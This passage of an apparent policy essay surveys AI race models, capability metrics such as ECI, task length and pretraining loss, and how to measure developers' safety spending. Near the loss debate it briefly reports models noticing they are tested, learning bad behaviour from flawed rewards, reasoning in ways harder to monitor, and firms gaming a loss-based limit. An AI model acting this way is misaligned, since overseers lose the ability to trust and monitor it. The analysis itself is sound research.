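Gan separates these forces by calculating how much an extra month's delay must lower the hazard, summed over the whole period, before a laboratory accepts it. (A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.) An industry choosing one pace for everyone would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025, which reflects only the cost of waiting for the profits. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 reflects the cost of waiting, 0.005 arises because the laboratory ignores the danger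 to others, and 0.075 comes from the race.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule on research shares | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

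Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the remaining 39 percent if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds. The contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects, because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for the prize.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both forces, since no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom, by contrast, warns that openness could erode the lead a careful developer needs, but Gan is describing complete and immediate publication. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

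### Why more safety spending may buy little safety

Gan's most useful result for measurement comes from raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The probability is 4.1 percent when the laboratories have the same 25 percent safety share and also follow a common rule on research.

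A ranking by safety investment would record a fivefold improvement at every laboratory but would not show that the race had become faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before. The model probably exaggerates how far real companies would go, because its laboratories lose nothing by abandoning their customers. But the direction of the response is plausible, because laboratories have less to gain from waiting once safety research has made the technology less dangerous.

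Many of these numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the research and safety shares, the growth of computing power, a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Gan sets the strength of safety learning to match another judgment in the scenario, that strict risk limits would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose a 50 percent research share.

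The 18 months is an input to Gan's model, and the 69 months is a result. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8 percent, but the contest accounts for less than half of the gap when Gan averages over the order of removal. If the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, the laboratories do not choose a 50 percent share, however strong the contest is.

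### How much speed a developer gains by skipping safety

Fudenberg and Koh's firms and Gan's laboratories choose their speed but not their safety spending. In *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and co-authors, developers choose only whether to be safe. Two developers race to complete *W* steps. A SAFE developer pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds. The winner receives a large prize *B*, and both earn a smaller income along the way. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*.

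If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, set out the payoffs per round, which reduce in this case to:

| Developer's choice | Against a SAFE rival | Against an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | *B*/(2*W*) | 0 |
| UNSAFE | (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) |

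Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but that doesn't guarantee that developers will be safe. Han and co-authors imagine a population of developers that copy whichever strategy has a high payoff. Safety spreads if its average payoff is higher than that of being unsafe, against a rival that is equally likely to be either. Adding up the payoffs in each row gives 1/2 > (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

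If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely. Below 33 percent, developers earn more if they all skip precautions. This does not show that the public should want them to, because the model counts only the developers' payoffs.

When the finish is distant, the income from each step matters more than the prize, and safe developers can prevail at levels of risk where unsafe ones would have won a short race. With Han and co-authors' settings and an even chance of exposure at each unsafe step, safety spreads even when *p* is below a third and all the developers would earn more by skipping it. A forecast of who will cut safety therefore needs an estimate of how near the finish is and how much time skipping precautions would save.

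The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues place the developers in networks. The network hardly changes the outcome when each developer has the same number of rivals, but unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few have many rivals and most have only a few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers.

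### Followers that gamble

In the 2013 model, a follower matters only because it might overtake the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the follower may cause the disaster itself. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

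A follower that is far behind has little chance even if it gambles, so it waits. One that has caught up can reach the same performance more safely. A follower in between is dangerous because it can win only by deploying something it doesn't yet understand. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it gambles if its enmity, multiplied by the chance that its inferior version would end the race, is large enough. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. The total risk therefore falls if a follower that would gamble catches up, but rises if a less hostile one does.

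Safer technology can also increase the risk of disaster in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can both wait until the follower has caught up, and then deploy only a safer version. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements help, and even small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed their most powerful versions anyway.

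The follower's real position may matter less than what its rival believes about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A small lead also matters less in their model when luck plays a large part, so a measure of the lead should come with a margin of error and a judgment of how much luck could still affect the race.

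### How the number of developers changes the picture

Even a complete description of the top two developers would omit the number of firms competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, the race becomes faster and riskier when more firms share the same resources. Firms expect to gain from reaching their goal when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect success to do more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try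 to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It may also leave more room for safety in a market with fewer firms than the critical size, but in a larger market it makes the race more dangerous. A larger safety budget at one company is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many rivals it has and what they are spending. Gan cites work by Jensen and colleagues (2023) on two related levers, computing prices and safety subsidies.

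Gan also finds that a larger field is more dangerous, even if each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. That calculation assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard stays the same as laboratories are added. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, each laboratory may choose to go more slowly, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

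The models differ in how much one careful developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safer, slower development leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's main example, one laboratory almost stops its capability research, and its two rivals respond by cutting theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from applying the same rule to all three. That laboratory could fairly receive top marks for responsible conduct, but its score would be a poor guide to how safe the race had become.

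Competition does not always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that companies competing to sell products built on another firm's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The result covers ordinary failures such as bad advice or offensive output, which cost the company responsible, but not catastrophes.

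### Why report several quantities

The clearest reason not to rely on one composite is that it needs a fixed weight for each component, while the effect of a larger lead on safety differs between these models. A larger lead makes the race safer in the 2013 model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it can make the leader less willing to wait. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, the effect depends on enmity and on how capable the follower is.

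Even within a single model, adding the lead to the safety gap would hide differences that affect how firms behave. In the example of the two firms facing a 9 percent hazard, both distances can be measured in years of full-speed work. The firms race if the lead is 0 and the safety gap is 0.7, but the leader slows down if the lead is 0.7 and the safety gap is 0. The sum is 0.7 in both cases. A reader with the separate figures can combine them for a particular purpose, but can't recover them from the total.

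Separate figures have drawbacks too, because they are harder to explain and a forecaster with ten numbers can find support for almost any conclusion. Several of the quantities, especially the hazard and the speed at which the safe level rises, have no agreed method of measurement, so reporting a range with the reasoning behind it would be more honest than giving a score. Predicting who will slow down requires at least the lead, the safety gap and the pace of both capability and safety research. The other entries in the table matter most when a race is close or hostile.

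| Model | What a measure must record | Prediction for leaders | Prediction for followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lead, safety gap, hazard, speed of safety research, delay before rivals see new systems | If pacing is stable, may slow down when the lead and safety gap are small enough; otherwise race | Race to catch up |
| Gan | Research and safety shares, safety knowledge, number of laboratories, reward for arriving early | All start level; one that slows down alone removes only part of the risk | Rivals of a laboratory that nearly stops slow down only partly |
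| *To regulate or not* | Speed gained by skipping safety, risk of disaster, nearness of the finish, chance of exposure | Get ahead by being unsafe | Fall behind by being safe, and may then copy the unsafe rival |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Each side's knowledge, enmity, effectiveness of the follower's weaker technology | May take more risk to finish before a follower gambles | Gamble if hostile and capable enough; otherwise wait |
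| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lead, what each side knows about it, role of luck | Cut safety if the lead is known to be small and luck matters little | Cut safety if close; compete less if far behind |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms, resources per firm, split between speed and safety | Favour speed more as the field grows | Favour speed more as the field grows, but slow down if a rival credibly commits to safety |

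## Measuring capability

The race models take each team's capability as given. Anyone measuring real developers has to estimate it, usually from tests of finished systems. These tests are only indirect evidence of how fast a company could build a decisive system.

### Averages of test scores

The simplest measure is an average. Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of benchmarks (standard tests scored the same way for every model), and its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the results. The weights can change the ranking. Suppose model A scores 90 on an easy test and 30 on a hard one, while model B scores 70 and 45. With equal weights, A is ahead, 60 to 57.5. If the hard test counts for 60 percent, B is ahead, 55 to 54.

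A benchmark also stops being useful once every leading model scores close to 100, because it can no longer tell them apart, and whoever runs the index has to replace it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes that Artificial Analysis switched to a different set of tests in September 2026, soon after Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, had used the old scores in a report. A developer's score can therefore change without any change in its model. High scores may also mean little in practice. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* says that by 2018 language models could beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

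Developers can raise a model's average score by training it on material that resembles the tests, or by letting it work longer on each question than a customer would pay for. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected some of this in a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used much more computation than similar tests of its American rivals, and thezvi expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

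### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with worn-out tests by estimating how hard each test is. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks in this way. Not every model has to take every test. If models A and B share one test, and B and C share a harder one, B's results link A to C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts that the model's score will be

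1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. The fitted curve is the same one that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the odds of winning a race. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 percent. Models at 160, 170 and 180 score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Each 10-point step on the index adds less to the score as the score approaches 100 percent.

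The numbers have no natural unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 180 is not 20 percent more capable than one at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ and argues that no existing measure has equal steps, so one more point can stand for different amounts of improvement at different places on the scale.

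Estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so a lead of two or three points may not be real.

A single axis also hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, which matters if that field is dangerous. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the scale with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. This describes models more fully but no longer produces a single ranking.

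### The length of tasks

METR, the testing organisation, uses a unit that people already understand. It times human experts on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If *h* is that length, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is roughly

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of 3-hour ones. People often misread the figure as the length of task that a model can do reliably.

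*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest problems. That range included GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours, even though the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as long.

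METR's tasks are also more self-contained and easier to grade than most real work, which depends on other people and on goals that change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks there than extrapolations of METR's results suggest. A developer that trained its models mainly on automatically graded work could increase their task length without improving them as much at anything else. Task length still suits forecasting better than an average does, because a day's work means the same thing from one year to the next.

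### Computing power

An outsider can estimate the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, without testing the model. The estimate is based on the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the training used and how long it lasted. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 10^26 operations. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating the most advanced models.

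Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The company's largest models may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

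The computing power used to train a model does not show how good that model is, so a developer with efficient methods can lead the field while staying under a computing threshold. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. A company's total supply of chips is still useful evidence about its future, because it also needs chips to run experiments and produce training data.

### Perplexity

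Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well they do it. Suppose the next four tokens in a passage are ones to which a model had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1)/4 = 1.15

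Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A better model might have assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 to the same tokens, giving a loss of 0.73 and a perplexity of 2.1. Most researchers quote the loss, also called log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a part of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

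Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and eventually to base shared limits on it. He argues that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, including abilities nobody has thought to test for. Benchmarks suitable for GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, but loss has remained informative. A company can measure loss before the later stages of training, and the measure does not depend on how much of the research AI has taken over. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

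The published series also shows how much loss can miss as a measure of capability. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, likewise suggests that the company was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the faster rate is unlikely to last.

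Pachocki concedes that companies test on different texts and train on different data. A developer whose training data resemble the test has an advantage. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 20 on the same 100 characters, but one divides them into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character removes this problem, giving 0.2 for both, but a fair comparison would still require a common text that no company had trained on.

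No model can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but nobody knows its value. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but only a third if it were 0.5.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

Anthropic replied with its own data on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises OpenAI for publishing its losses and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and both companies have a commercial interest in which measure is adopted.

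His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The table lists loss alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, using figures from Kaplan's article as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Anthropic's version of ECI |
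|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
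| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Even Anthropic's recent models rank differently on the two measures, since Opus 5.5 has a worse loss than the August internal model but a better capability score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

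Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's, but Faisal stresses that the companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The capability scores are a fairer comparison, but they still favour Anthropic somewhat because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse than it is, without weakening the final product, by changing how training ends or training partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In a public ranking, companies want to look strong instead, so how they try to cheat on a measure depends on what it is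 used for.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe by pushing companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can learn bad behaviour from flaws in the reward. In automated audits of four Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

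A good reply on OpenAI's side is its finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this. Loss may therefore reveal a danger that a capability index doesn't measure, and he would keep it as one measure among several. But loss is of little use for ranking different companies until they agree on a common test.

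### Leads in points and leads in months

A lead in points is hard to use. A company that wants to know whether it can afford a two-month delay needs its lead in months, which requires knowing how fast the field is moving:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points/points gained per year

*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's estimate that its models had gained about 13.6 points a year on its version of ECI up to Claude Opus 4.6. *dprkay's Shortform* puts the more recent trend at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026). A lead of 6.9 points is worth about six months of progress at the older rate and about three at the newer one, so a lead that stays the same in points can shrink in months when progress speeds up.

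Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher, looks up dates instead of choosing a rate. He compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on a fixed version of Artificial Analysis' tests, and finds when a closed model first reached each open model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives his figures for December 3, 2026. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier, so open models were about three months behind.

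The same method put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on the day of its release. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model had come out. A lead given in months should therefore include the date it was measured, and it is best to compare two developers either on the same date or each at its own release. The method also counts from public release, so it leaves out any time the closed model spent inside its company before then.

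Other estimates of the lag differ because they use other tests. Epoch AI estimated about four months in September, and Mozilla got 4.4 months from METR's task lengths. Tom's Hardware reports both figures, which are for open models in general. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But progress was faster in 2026, so the later months contain more improvement, a point thezvi makes about Kimi K3.

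A follower three months behind may also need more than three months to reach the leader's current level alone, because followers can copy the leader's proven methods and train on its models' answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely. The larger figure may matter more to a leader thinking about slowing down, because a follower that depends on copying would slow down too.

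### Models that the public cannot see

All public rankings leave out unreleased models, which can cause an error as large as the lead a ranking is meant to measure. In November 2026, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of ECI, and its best internal model scored 186.3. If a rival had released a model at 181, a public table would have put the rival first, although Anthropic already had a stronger system in use. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point difference equals nearly three months of progress, about the same as Raschka's gap between open and closed models.

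Ranking companies by their released models can give the wrong order, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time and progress at different rates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, with a loss of 0.732, but Anthropic had no ECI score for it, so nobody outside the two companies could say which had the more capable internal model.

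Hidden models can also distort estimates of the pace of progress. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the findings. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the change. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

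The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is less certain than its speed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds the acceleration in ordinary ECI scores, without internal data, and notes that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its recent acceleration is weak evidence that it will keep speeding up.

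Readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Still, an outside estimate based on the internal models is better evidence about the pace of the race than a precise ranking of the products on sale.

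### Choosing a measure for each use

The best starting point for predicting which developer will arrive first is each developer's trend on an ECI-style scale, including internal models wherever possible. Loss can give an early indication of how capable a company's next model will be, and the company's total computing power is evidence of how much research it can do. The prediction is still an extrapolation, and it is less reliable if AI is changing the speed of research.

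Predicting which developers will cut back on safety requires an estimate of how far ahead or behind they believe they are, preferably in months. A public index can work well even when it ranks developers incorrectly, because a company that believes it has fallen behind may react the same way as one that has. Private information about a company's rivals would improve the forecast only if the company has it too.

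Rank matters least for judging who is acting responsibly, because a company in fifth place may still have a dangerous system, perhaps one it uses only internally. A general index can miss such a system, since a specialised model with a low score could be very good at attacking computer networks. Tests of specific dangerous abilities are more useful, and developers should have to pass them whether or not a rival is ahead.

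## Measuring safety investment and safety results

Evidence about a developer's safety comes from what it spends, what practices it follows and how its systems behave in tests. Outsiders have ranked developers on practices and on test results. Spending is mostly secret, and the few disclosures use different definitions.

### Computing power for safety

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much of its research computing went to safety in one sample week, July 13 to 20. The share was about 6 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

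Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its computing power for AI research and development that went to safety work, such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It leaves out the chips that answer customers' requests, so it isn't directly comparable with shares of total computing power. The laboratories in Gan's model give safety 5 percent of all their computing power and capability research 50 percent. Anthropic's method would put their safety share at 5/55, or about 9 percent. If research and development took 55 percent of Anthropic's total computing power, its 6 percent would be 3.3 percent of that total.

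A low safety share does not necessarily mean neglect. Infobae notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large frontier model. Among research tasks carried out by AI agents, the safety share was 12 percent, twice the overall share, possibly because the largest training runs make up less of that part of the total.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing in a week, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one large training run. If it pauses the run and leaves the chips idle, the safety share rises from 6 percent to 10 percent (6 of 60 units), although the company has done no more safety work. An average over a year, published with the absolute amounts, would be much harder to misread.

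Chip-hours can misstate a safety team's share of computing power because chips differ in speed. If the team gets 10 of every 100 chip-hours, but on old chips a third as fast as the rest, it has only 3.6 percent of the computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run, with the type of chip, the hours used, the user and the kind of work. Auditors would then convert the hours to a common unit and separate capability research from everything else.

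Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). It also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Dean and Larsen are more cautious, arguing that basic logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to mislabel their work. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

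Dean and Larsen want to detect changes such as a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter there, but it would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. So auditors could probably confirm a large slowdown at a company before they could confirm a rise in its safety share from 6 to 9 percent.

### Work that also improves the product

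Companies have to decide how to count research that makes a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, began largely as alignment research and then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Similarly, a model that cheats on programming tasks worries safety researchers and annoys paying customers.

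The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and so calls its figures conservative. The choice of rule could make a large difference, so two companies doing identical research could truthfully report different safety shares. Suppose that out of 100 units of research computing, 6 are clearly for safety, 84 are clearly for capability and 10 serve both equally. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 percent, splitting the shared work evenly gives 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety gives 16 percent.

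The best rule for counting safety investment depends on how the figure will be used. Someone predicting whether a company will cut safety under pressure should leave out work that pays for itself, while someone judging whether the company is acting responsibly should count all work that reduces the risk, even if it also brings in customers. Anthropic's rule is closer to the one needed for prediction. A company could serve both purposes by reporting safety work that also brings in customers as a separate category.

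### Promises, staff and money

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to receiving the 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

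Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would have become less than 20 percent of its total as the company acquired more, because the promise covered only what it had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips and the company later had 500,000, the promised 20,000 would be 4 percent of the new total. The wording also left unclear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or receive that amount spread over the period. For these reasons, and because OpenAI's 20 percent was a promise while Anthropic's 6 percent is a measurement, the two figures are not directly comparable.

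Counting staff avoids the problem of idle or outdated chips, but it still requires deciding who works on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on artificial general intelligence safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A count that included engineers who build filters for harmful requests would have been higher. A reorganisation may also look like a cut, because people can move to another team and continue the same work.

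Financial accounts are of limited help in measuring safety investment. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

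The published accounts allow only a crude estimate of safety spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that was for research and the July share was typical, safety computing cost about $270 million over the six months, or about $135 million if only a quarter was for research. Neither figure includes salaries.

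Developers also invest in safety when they delay work because of risks. According to its filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The delay may have cost the company more than many research projects, but it would not appear in the numerator of a computing share.

### Why equal spending can buy unequal safety

Two developers that each give 6 percent of their research computing to safety may do very different amounts of safety work. If one uses a million chips for research and the other uses 100,000, the first has 60,000 chips for safety and the second has 6,000. An interpretability method that works on any model takes about the same resources to invent at either company, so the larger one has an advantage unless its models are also more dangerous.

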